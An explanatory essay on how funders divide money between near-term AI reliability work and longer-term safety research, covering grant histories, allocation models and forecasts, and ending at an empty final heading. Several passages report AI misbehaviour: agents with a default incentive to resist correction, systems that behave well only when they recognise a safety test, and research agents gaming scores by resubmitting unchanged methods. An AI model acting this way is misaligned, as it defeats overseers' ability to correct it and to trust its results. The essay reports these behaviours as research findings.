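# How funders prioritise near-term reliability work against longer-term AI safety research

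## Reliability, longer-term safety and how research money is divided

Governments, foundations and AI companies fund research on making AI dependable and safe. Some of this money goes to reliability research, which aims to make AI systems perform their intended tasks consistently under the conditions in which people use them. An example is ensuring that software never steers two aircraft into each other. Some also goes to longer-term safety research, which aims to prevent severe harm from systems more capable or autonomous than today's, such as a future system that resists its operators' attempts to correct it.

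A research topic can move from longer-term safety to reliability once companies start selling the kind of system it concerns, even if the research itself has not changed. This makes it harder to compare spending on the two categories across years.

### Six labels and what funders mean by them

Funders use a few terms to describe the work they want, and the meanings are easiest to see in actual projects. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, summarises its 2015 grants in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which includes an example for each term.

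*Reliability* here usually means evidence that a system will keep working, up to mathematical proof. André Platzer received a grant to extend KeYmaera, a tool for proving that a software-controlled machine stays within safe limits. Engineers had already applied it to ACAS X, an airborne collision-avoidance system, but this took considerable effort. Platzer wanted to make such proofs easier for systems that contain AI.

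*Safety* is the broadest of the terms, covering both accidents with present systems and loss of control over future ones. Benja Fallenstein, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the longer-term problem, building toy models of a "corrigible" agent, which has no incentive to stop its programmers from changing its goal. An agent with a goal has that incentive by default, because it would no longer pursue the goal if its programmers changed it.

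*Scalability* is whether a method still works and remains practical to use as models, data or uses grow. Stefano Ermon's project addressed a trade-off in probabilistic reasoning, which a self-driving car might use to estimate whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact methods are accurate but become impractical on large problems, while approximate methods can handle large problems but mostly don't guarantee accuracy. Ermon proposed scalable methods that would also certify how accurate each answer was.

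Funders use *privacy* to mean keeping personal or confidential data from people with no right to it while a system learns from that data or acts on it. David Parkes studied ways for many AI systems with different owners to learn together without exposing each system's information. More recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, has worked with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

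*Ethics* covers the moral questions that AI raises and attempts to build moral judgement into machines. Vincent Conitzer's team tried to build in moral judgement, and planned to use moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning to find the features that people weigh besides consequences, such as rights, promises and motives, and then program those features into a system. *Interpretability* means methods for finding out why an AI system behaves as it does. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University had a grant for making AI systems explain their decisions to people.

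None of these terms has a fixed meaning. The 2015 grant-makers used "control" to mean keeping people in charge of a system once it is running. "AI control" is also one of the three research areas in AI Forge, a programme that two US agencies launched in 2026, but the notice to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, gives its objective as "ensuring reliable performance", which is close to the definition of reliability. Formal proof has moved the other way, from reliability towards longer-term safety. Platzer's proofs for aircraft software look like reliability work, yet in *Funded projects* the British agency ARIA lists formal verification among the specialisms of its Safeguarded AI programme. Spending totals based on these labels therefore partly reflect how funders use the terms.

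### One project under several labels

One research project can also fit several of these labels. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to develop systems that recognise situations their designers didn't anticipate. The Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* describes algorithms that detect these "unknown unknowns", act cautiously and ask humans for help.

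Part of the method extends a technique called conformal prediction. A classifier gives each pairing of an input *x* with a possible answer *y* a score *s(x, y)*, which is high when the pairing looks unusual. The designer computes the scores for *n* past cases with known answers and sets a threshold *q* equal to the ⌈0.95(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest score. For a new input, the system returns every answer whose score is at most *q*. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the returned set has at least a 95 per cent probability of containing the right answer. A large set indicates high uncertainty.

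The guarantee no longer holds when the world changes or a new category appears, which is when a warning matters most. Dietterich proposed building anomaly detection into the score so that classifiers would behave safely when they met new categories or shifts in their data.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital could use this at once in a model that reads scans. The model would flag a scan showing a disease absent from its training data and pass it to a radiologist. This is both reliability and robustness research, since it concerns performance under unusual inputs. The same ability would also help people oversee a much stronger system whose work nobody can check line by line, because a trustworthy signal that the system is beyond its competence would help them see where to look. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that helped to pay for the 2015 grants, had such systems in mind when it named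 calibration of uncertainty and robustness to changes of context among the directions it found most promising, though with low confidence.

Reliability work and longer-term safety research overlap only partly. A detector of this kind catches a system that does not understand its situation, but it would do little about the problem Fallenstein was working on, which is a system that understands its situation and pursues the wrong goal. Funding reliability work would therefore not remove the need to fund longer-term safety research.

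### Where the near-term/long-term division came from

Researchers were separating long-term questions from present ones before 2015. The AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, convened a panel on "Long-Term AI Futures" in 2008–09. The division entered grant-making through a document that the Future of Life Institute prepared around a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the published version, has one part headed "short-term" and another headed "long-term". More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that accompanied the original document.

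The short-term part covers economics, law and ethics (including privacy), and computer science. The long-term part revisits the four computer-science headings for more powerful systems.

| Heading | Short-term topics | Long-term topics |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: proving that a system meets its specification | Proofs for self-driving cars and for the software beneath an AI system | Proofs about systems that modify or improve themselves |
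| Validity: whether a system that meets its specification also behaves well | Badly written goals, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again | Learning human values; how learned concepts carry over to radically new settings |
| Security | Hacking and manipulation by outsiders | "Containers" for systems that might themselves do harm |
| Control | Handing a vehicle over from computer to driver and back | Systems that do not resist shutdown or correction |

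Some of the long-term entries are harder versions of their near-term counterparts, and others raise new obstacles. For example, a program that rewrites itself would ideally prove each new version safe before switching to it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult because a sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a successor with equally powerful reasoning is safe. Work on self-driving cars would not have run into this problem. Neither part has a heading for interpretability, which is now a standard topic in research agendas.

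Russell and colleagues justified having a long-term list by comparing the research to home insurance, where a modest premium makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is non-negligible. The comparison supports spending something on the research but doesn't establish how much, because it doesn't define "modest".

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a grants programme, and the institute opened a first round worth about $6 million without dividing the budget between the two lists. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if AI came to far exceed its current capabilities. Applicants could qualify by addressing advanced AI directly or by working on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term solution. Fallenstein's project fits the first route and Dietterich's the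 second.

The Future of Life Institute published a rough expected split of its funding by field: 50 per cent for computer science, 20 for policy, 15 for law, ethics and economics, and 15 for education. It said the final shares would depend on the quality of applications. Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 teams won grants. The institute first announced awards of about $7 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists $6.5 million. The one large policy centre, at Oxford and Cambridge, was to get $1.5 million, a little over a fifth of either total. The four conference and education grants came to $448,807, or six to seven per cent, about half the share expected for education. One small grant went to Owen Cotton-Barratt to model how funders should trade off near-term safety projects against long-term ones.

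### What the division runs together

Outside the grants programme, people divided into two camps, one for each list. Baum (2016) reported that many AI researchers had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it a distraction from AI's "very real problems". By 2018 Baum was describing "presentist" and "futurist" factions.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, objected that near-term and long-term issues are connected. Policies, collaborations and research directions chosen now can shape long-term outcomes, so people worried about the long term should care about present work. People worried about the present can use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term. This is an argument for cooperation, but it gives funders no way to choose between competing proposals.

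Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made the more damaging criticism, which is that the two terms do not name one distinction. They found definitions in which "near-term" refers to when a problem arises while "long-term", in the same text, refers to how advanced the technology is. They separated four scales: how capable the AI systems in question are, how soon the effects on society come, how certain the evidence is, and how extreme the harm could be. Each is a matter of degree. (A later systematic review, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also concluded that the two-way split may oversimplify the field.)

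Two of the 2015 grants come out on the scales roughly as follows.

| Scale | Dietterich: noticing the unfamiliar | Fallenstein: correctable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the system | Current classifiers and planners, with later systems in view | Far beyond anything in use in 2015 |
| Timing of the effects | From first use onwards | Once such systems exist |
| Certainty of the evidence | High: existing models already fail on unfamiliar inputs | Low at the time: theory and toy models |
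| Extremity of the harm | From one wrong diagnosis upwards | Severe, possibly worldwide |

Fallenstein's project falls at the long-term end of every scale, so "long-term" describes it well enough. Dietterich's falls at different points on different scales, and a funder would learn little about it from either "near-term" or "long-term". Other work fits neither camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave the example of applications that need large amounts of data and are already changing privacy norms, with consequences that may last for generations. They suspected that the division into near-term and long-term had led researchers to neglect such questions, along with effects five or ten years away.

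The confusion also leads people to mistake what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the exchange as a disagreement about how important and tractable work on those risks is now, which is the question a funder has to answer.

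The critics concede that the scales are correlated, because people who want to work on the most extreme harms often have to accept speculative evidence. This correlation is why the two clusters formed, and why "near-term" and "longer-term" are still useful shorthand for describing a budget, though not for judging a single proposal.

### From agenda to award

A priority passes through five steps before a researcher receives funding. AI Forge is an example from government. The first step is an agenda. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which included a line calling for a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, cites that line as a starting point for AI Forge. The second step is budget guidance. The White House tells agencies what to favour in their spending requests, and Congress then votes the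 funds.

The third step is the funding call. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic science, drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies, then issued a report and a request for information in June. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the choice of topics on the grounds that they are neglected because they lack immediate commercial applications. The last step is review and award. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* says that an outside administrator, Riverside Research, handles the first review. It listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects at the time of its count.

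In a programme like this, officials make the decisive choice between reliability and longer-term safety when they set the agenda and word the call for proposals, because reviewers can only rank applications that fall within the call's scope.

A foundation can move faster and choose later. Kumar (2016), in *Grants Timeline*, dates the institute's call for proposals to 22 January 2015 and the first payments to 1 September. The call took its agenda from the priorities document and its budget guidance from the donor. Reviewers rated proposals by expected benefit per dollar, counting both the chance of success and the importance of succeeding. These criteria are close to tractability and importance, two of the three tests that many foundations now apply. The institute also considered the third, neglectedness, by seeking projects that NSF, DARPA and corporate laboratories would generally not fund.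 Eleven years later, DARPA and NSF were inviting work on interpretability and control.

Open Philanthropy worked with the institute from the announcement of the call but did not fix its own contribution until late June. Its staff read first-round applications and told the institute around May to expect at least $1 million. They settled on $1,186,000 once the review panel had picked out the strongest proposals, and the money allowed the institute to fund projects further down the ranking. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without this money. They also thought that ten proposals had probably reached the second round only because their adviser Dario Amodei, a member of the review panel, argued for them; four of the ten won grants. Because of reviewers' advice,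 the institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this might have helped to drive away some strong teams and left deep learning under-represented.

AI companies set their priorities earlier, when managers assign staff and computing power to internal research. They do this without a public call for proposals, so outsiders can examine only what a company publishes and the grants it makes to others.

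Each kind of evidence therefore covers a different part of the funding process. Formal arguments can show what a funder ought to do, given certain assumptions, whether or not any funder does it. Policy documents record the agenda, but publishing an agenda doesn't commit anyone to funding it. Funding calls are firmer evidence because they set out who may apply and on what terms. Surveys and experiments provide evidence about the judgement of researchers and reviewers.

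Counts of awards come closest to showing what funders pay for, but they too rely on labels that can be misleading. Eighteen months into the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy had grown more worried about proposals that were about AI safety in name only, with researchers continuing work they would have done anyway. A count based on titles and abstracts would include every such project as new spending on safety.

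## Arguments and models for dividing a research budget

A funder who thinks reliability research and longer-term safety research both deserve money must still decide how to divide it. There are good arguments on each side, and most have good replies, so funders can rarely work out a specific split from argument alone. Economists and philosophers have built simple models that calculate one, but the results depend on quantities that nobody has measured well.

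### The case for reliability first

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points to misinformation and algorithmic discrimination as harms that AI already causes. Reliability research can reduce some of these harms within a year or two, and the case for funding it doesn't depend on forecasts. But companies have their own reasons to fix failures that their customers notice. A public grant to stop a bank's chatbot misquoting balances has little additionality if the bank would have paid for the same work anyway. This objection is weaker where the people harmed are not the customers. An employer who buys a hiring tool may never learn that it rejects good applicants, and the applicants have no contract with the company that made it. Public money for reliability probably achieves the most in cases like that.

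Reliability researchers also find out quickly whether they are making progress. A team improving a program that reads medical scans can test each change within a week on scans with known diagnoses. Longer-term safety research mostly lacks such a test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, explain why in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*: researchers cannot put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it misbehaves. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. Money spent on reliability is therefore less likely to go to work that leads nowhere. But how easily researchers can measure progress on a problem has little to do with how much harm the problem could cause, and a funder who pays only for measurable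 progress will never fund the development of tests for problems that don't yet have any.

Many people have little interest in the far future and care about the near future or their own communities, as Baum (2015) observed in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*. Research with visible benefits now may be easier to defend to them, and may build public trust and support for the rest of the programme. But people can also trust a system more than it deserves. If it handles ordinary cases correctly 999 times in 1,000, its users will be tempted to stop checking, and then nobody will be watching when a serious failure comes. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to reduce checking too, since companies and militaries that keep paying for human checks may lose to rivals that don't.

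Perhaps the best argument for reliability work is that its results may carry over to later systems, as with Dietterich's detector for unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues hold that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions, and that society need not choose between addressing one and the other. But they also report that some aspects of robustness improve as models get larger, and so may not need special research, while others stay the same or get worse. A more capable system can also fail in ways that a weaker one cannot. For example, it might recognise a safety test and behave well only during the test. A method developed on systems too weak to do this may not work on systems that can.

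### The case for longer-term safety first

The most common argument for longer-term safety research is that the potential harm is so large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) started from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. He estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he modelled, the right amount was at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, which is more than $310 billion for the United States. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is far more than is being spent now.

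Others reach much larger figures by counting all the future generations that an extinction would prevent. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that high estimates of the danger tend to weaken this case. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that every century humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If a research programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, the gain is *fv*, whatever *r* is. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one more century, because the same danger returns in the next. The gain becomes very large only if humanity is passing through a "time of perils" after which the risk falls sharply and stays low.

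This objection doesn't apply to Jones's estimate, because it places no value on future generations. Its weakness is that research might not reduce the risk by much. A solution would be valuable because the stakes are large, but a grant might not contribute to one.

Longer-term safety also looks neglected. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, and that figure includes work on present systems. A small field may offer early discoveries that researchers in a crowded one have already made. It may also be small because researchers have few good ideas about what to do, in which case extra money would mostly go to weak proposals. A funder can partly tell whether the field lacks money or ideas by looking at the applications it rejects. If good proposals are failing for lack of money, the field is neglected, but if the panel struggles to find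 enough proposals worth funding, the field isn't short of money.

A company that launches first keeps the profit but shares the harm from a catastrophe with everyone else, so it will tend to underinvest in preventing one. Bengio and colleagues describe developers as choosing between risking an unsafe system and falling behind competitors who accept that risk. DARPA justified AI Forge by pointing to a similar gap in commercial investment. However, companies have a reason to fund much alignment research, since an assistant that deceives its users or ignores their instructions is a poor product. The gap is widest for failures that are rare, that appear only in systems nobody yet sells, or that harm people with no connection to the company.

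Finally, some research may be impossible to hurry. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. If a safety method needs five discoveries in sequence, hiring five times as many people in the last year won't produce it. Ord was less certain of this argument than of the others he discussed, and he also gave the main argument against it. People who start decades early are "nearsighted", so they may choose the wrong risk or approach, or do laboriously what later tools would make easy. He thought this might make specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth if done later.

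### Three tests and a rule

The tests of importance, tractability and neglectedness fit together in a formula. The benefit of an extra dollar is the product of

- importance: the benefit from solving a given share of the problem;
- tractability: the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve;
- neglectedness: the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources.

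Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of benefit, and that a 10 per cent increase in resources would solve another 1 per cent of it. If the field receives $50 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 2 per cent increase, which solves 0.2 per cent of the problem and yields 2 units. In a field that receives $500 million, the same $1 million yields only 0.2 units. People sometimes use only part of the formula. One survey, for example, multiplies researchers' scores for importance and tractability but leaves out neglectedness, so a funder can't use the resulting ranking of problems to work out where the next dollar would do most.

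Neglectedness matters because returns diminish as funding grows, and *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to expect a particular rate of decline. When researchers have very little idea how hard a problem is, the effort it needs could be anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Going from $10 million to $20 million then has about the same chance of solving it as going from $100 million to $200 million. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total resources, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 divided by the total, so that dollar is worth ten times as much to a field with $10 million as to one with $100 million.

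A funder who knew these values would keep moving money to whichever area has the higher marginal return until the two returns are equal. As long as another million would do more good in longer-term safety than in reliability, shifting a million there increases the total good done. Because only the effect of additional money counts, longer-term safety could matter far more than reliability overall and still be the wrong place for the next grant, if its researchers already had all the money they could use well.

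### Dividing $100 million

In a toy model, a public funder divides $100 million between near-term reliability work, which gets *x* million, and longer-term safety research, which gets *y* million. The total benefit is *a*√*x* + *b*√*y*, where *a* and *b* express how valuable each kind of work is. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since quadrupling the spending on one kind of work only doubles its benefit. The total benefit is greatest when the marginal returns, *a*/(2√*x*) and *b*/(2√*y*), are equal, which happens when *y*/*x* = (*b*/*a*)². If *a* and *b* are the same, the funder splits the money 50/50.

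Now suppose that companies already spend $60 million on reliability. The benefit from reliability becomes *a*√(60 + *x*), and the funder does best by spending $20 million on reliability and $80 million on longer-term safety, which brings the total for each to $80 million. The funder values the two kinds of work as before and has only taken account of the companies' spending.

Suppose instead that companies spend nothing and that 20 per cent of reliability work also counts towards longer-term safety. The longer-term total is then *y* + 0.2*x*, and the best share for reliability rises to about 69 per cent. Longer-term safety gets about $31 million directly and the equivalent of $14 million through the spillover. The argument that results carry over can therefore support a large shift towards reliability even when most results don't carry over. But this shift depends on the spillover running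 only one way. If 20 per cent of longer-term work also improved reliability, the best split would return to 50/50.

In the last variation, longer-term safety has twice the stakes of reliability (*b* = 2*a*) but only a 25 per cent chance of being ready in time. Its expected weight is a quarter of 2*a*, or half of *a*. The budget is split in proportion to the squares of the weights, so reliability gets four times as much as longer-term safety, or 80 per cent of the total.

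The square root is an arbitrary choice. The table gives the same cases with Cotton-Barratt's logarithm in its place.

| Assumption | Reliability / longer-term, square root | Reliability / longer-term, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Companies already spend $60 million on reliability | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
| 20% of reliability work also counts as longer-term | 69 / 31 | 63 / 37 |
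| Longer-term worth twice as much, 25% chance of being ready | 80 / 20 | 67 / 33 |

The shape of the curve matters less here than the assumptions about value, readiness and other people's spending. With the square root, an even split comes within about 5 per cent of the greatest possible benefit in every row, so a funder who can't settle the argument loses little by dividing the money roughly equally. This doesn't hold for a funder who believes the stakes are extreme. If *b* is 100 times *a*, even with a 25 per cent chance of readiness, the square-root model gives reliability less than 0.2 per cent of the budget and the logarithm gives it about 4 per cent. People who reject such a result have to say whether they think the stakes are lower or the research is less likely to work.

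The model assumes that companies will keep spending their $60 million whatever the public funder does, but they might cut back as grants arrive. It also assumes smooth returns from the first dollar, although a laboratory that needs five people and a large computer may produce nothing on half its budget. It omits harmful spillovers, such as safety research that makes AI models more capable. It adds all benefits together, so a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can equal many small improvements, though some people would give the catastrophe extra weight. Finally, it fixes the chance of being ready at 25 per cent, regardless of how much or how early the funder spends. Models of timing are meant to improve on this last assumption.

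### When to spend

In a 2014 essay, Ord considered when different kinds of work are most useful. Experts in a survey of 174 had recently given a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and leading researchers had given 2050. Because that left 25 to 35 years, he thought people should spend the next decade mainly on building the field, improving their own skills and institutions, and working out which direction to take. He reasoned that an hour of early recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later, and that most research on specific risks could wait until those risks were clearer.

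Cotton-Barratt objected that nobody knew how long the wait would be. If advanced AI came early, there would have been little time for anyone to work on its safety, so each extra unit of work in that scenario would count for more. He compared research for "AI soon", meaning within 20 years, with research for "AI later", 20 to 70 years away. The relative value of soon-focused work is the product of three ratios:

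- how likely the soon scenario is compared with the later one;
- how relevant today's work would be in each, which captures nearsightedness;
- how much work the later problem will receive in total, divided by the total for the soon problem.

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable, even though they thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely.

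That calculation counts only the direct effect of research. Cotton-Barratt also built a model in which today's work attracts more work later, so that a 1 per cent boost to a field persists as the field grows. The amount of past work matters in this model, and the later problem had received about three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth was probably between the two models and tentatively concluded that soon-focused work deserved more attention. The inputs were very uncertain, and the direct model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for each ratio and 153 with the highest.

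Cotton-Barratt's models address how to spend the longer-term part of a budget, not how to divide the budget between longer-term safety and reliability, because both of his scenarios belong to longer-term safety. The models also counter a common argument for reliability work, that advanced AI probably won't come soon. He showed that an improbable scenario can still be the best place for the next dollar if few people are preparing for it. He also suspected that people underinvest in such scenarios because it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards.

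*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, addressed when philanthropists associated with effective altruism should spend their money. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The paper put these philanthropists' combined endowment at about $46 billion and concluded that they should probably be spending more now. One of the funders it named, the FTX Foundation, collapsed with its parent company in November 2022, which shows that money saved for later research can be lost.

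### Reserving a fixed share

Funders could reserve a fixed share of their budgets instead of estimating marginal returns. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The work they had in mind includes improving robustness and interpretability, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, and studying failures so far seen only in theory or laboratory experiments.

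A fixed share is easier for outsiders to check than a claim about marginal returns. A company that spends a third of its budget on safety would also be at less of a disadvantage if its rivals committed to the same share. A fixed share might also protect safety spending when a launch is late and managers want every engineer on the product.

But the proposal doesn't settle the division between reliability and longer-term safety, because both count towards the third. A company with a $9 billion research budget could spend its whole $3 billion on reducing wrong answers from its current products. Bengio and colleagues did ask for this work to be done "with an eye toward powerful future systems", but that condition is hard to audit. They justified the figure by the stakes and the small amount of existing work, not by a model. Those reasons support a large increase, but they don't show why it should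 be a third rather than a fifth or a half. A uniform share also ignores what others spend, which in the $100 million example was enough to move the best split from 50/50 to 20/80. And if the safety label brings funding, managers have a reason to apply it too broadly. The proposal is best understood as a minimum that protects safety research from being displaced by other work, with a separate decision about what to fund within it.

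### If "longer-term" means next year

In 2014 Ord could assume that researchers had decades, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, greatly shortened its estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the highest chance any of them had given it of happening before 2029 was 50 per cent. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

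Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts abruptly, having reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that they had barely moved. The biggest influence was a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI to reach a different conclusion. In OpenAI's figures, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more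 slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts implied.

The forecasts matter even to a funder that doesn't accept the 2027 date. Suppose it puts a 40 per cent chance on such systems arriving by the end of 2028 and 60 per cent on a later date. The first ratio in Cotton-Barratt's direct model becomes 0.67. With his 2015 medians for the other two ratios, research for the early scenario is about ten times as valuable per dollar as research for the later one, if researchers can finish it in time.

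Shorter forecasts make the problem more urgent but also leave less time to solve it. In the $100 million example, if urgency doubles *b* from 2*a* to 4*a* but the chance of being ready falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent, the best split doesn't change. The forecasts are more useful for choosing projects within each category. If a call for proposals issued in December 2026 moved as fast as the Future of Life Institute's did in 2015, it would pay out in July or August 2027, and a student starting a doctorate on that money would graduate after 2030. Extra staff or computing power for a team already at work could produce results sooner. Reliability projects can also finish too late, since a three-year project to correct the errors of 2026 models may end when nobody uses those models any more.

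This makes slow research look like a poor choice, but the forecasts could be wrong by years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he criticises plans that need more time than that, as well as plans that assume the decisive events come in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, similarly argues that the uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work. In an interview that Robert Wiblin summarised in August, Ord granted that work for short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balance. This suggests that a funder should pay for some projects that could finish within months and some that would take years, but cut slow projects that would also be useless if AI came early.

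### When AI does the measurable research

Automated research could change the allocation as well as the deadline. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Some would usually count as reliability or privacy problems, such as making claims that a source doesn't support or revealing personal information. Others, such as power seeking and deception, are standard concerns of longer-term safety. Researchers already had benchmarks for all ten.

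Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. The researchers disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one benchmark from the agents to check whether the improvement was real. The agents reduced all ten failures, and the leading methods also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks.

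For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, against 20 per cent for the human researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers used for training, while the researchers were paid $150. In an early test on a much larger system, an agent running on one Claude model trained an unfinished version of a more capable one to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version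 after Anthropic's full training.

In these models, whether money should now move to hard-to-measure problems depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that measurable and hard-to-measure problems are equally valuable, and that an agent's hour is as good as a researcher's, which the study didn't establish. Measurable work then costs 37.5 times less than before. With square-root returns, a funder should put 97 per cent of the budget into measurable work. With logarithmic returns, the split stays at 50/50. If returns diminish faster than that, money should move to hard-to-measure problems. For instance, if the remaining harm is inversely proportional to the work done, measurable problems should get just 14 per cent. This last case fits a fixed list of failures, since a benchmark score can't rise above 100 per cent. It fits less well if new failures appear as fast as agents correct the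 old ones.

The case for moving people is stronger than the case for moving money. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If so, researchers who spend time improving benchmark scores have less time for work that agents can't yet do. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, which also suggests that experts' time is better spent elsewhere. Experts still need to spend some of that time on supervision, because the researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

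Agents can't yet reliably exercise much of the judgement that longer-term safety depends on. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is itself systematically flawed. Examples include deciding whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a strong one, and combining many results into a verdict. Ten papers may each suggest that a new system is safe, but if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one. Training agents on human approval could make matters worse, because the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers don't notice. Chen and colleagues have a related concern that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because failures that appear only over days of autonomous work take far longer to test for than the ones they studied.

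Another task on Bowkis and colleagues' list is choosing which research to support. They compare the people in a heavily automated research programme to a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. AI can help with part of this. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published papers, introduced a flaw into a copy of each, and asked models to pick the sounder version. Claude Opus 5 was right 77.9 per cent of the time, though the models tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific or conventional.

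Judging which proposal is more worthwhile is harder, for people as well as models. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which human agreement was relatively high, at an estimated 77 per cent. The best model they tested matched the researchers' preference in 60 per cent of these pairs. The researchers themselves agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals with one another, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had excluded preferences not held with strong confidence.

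## What United States research plans have put first

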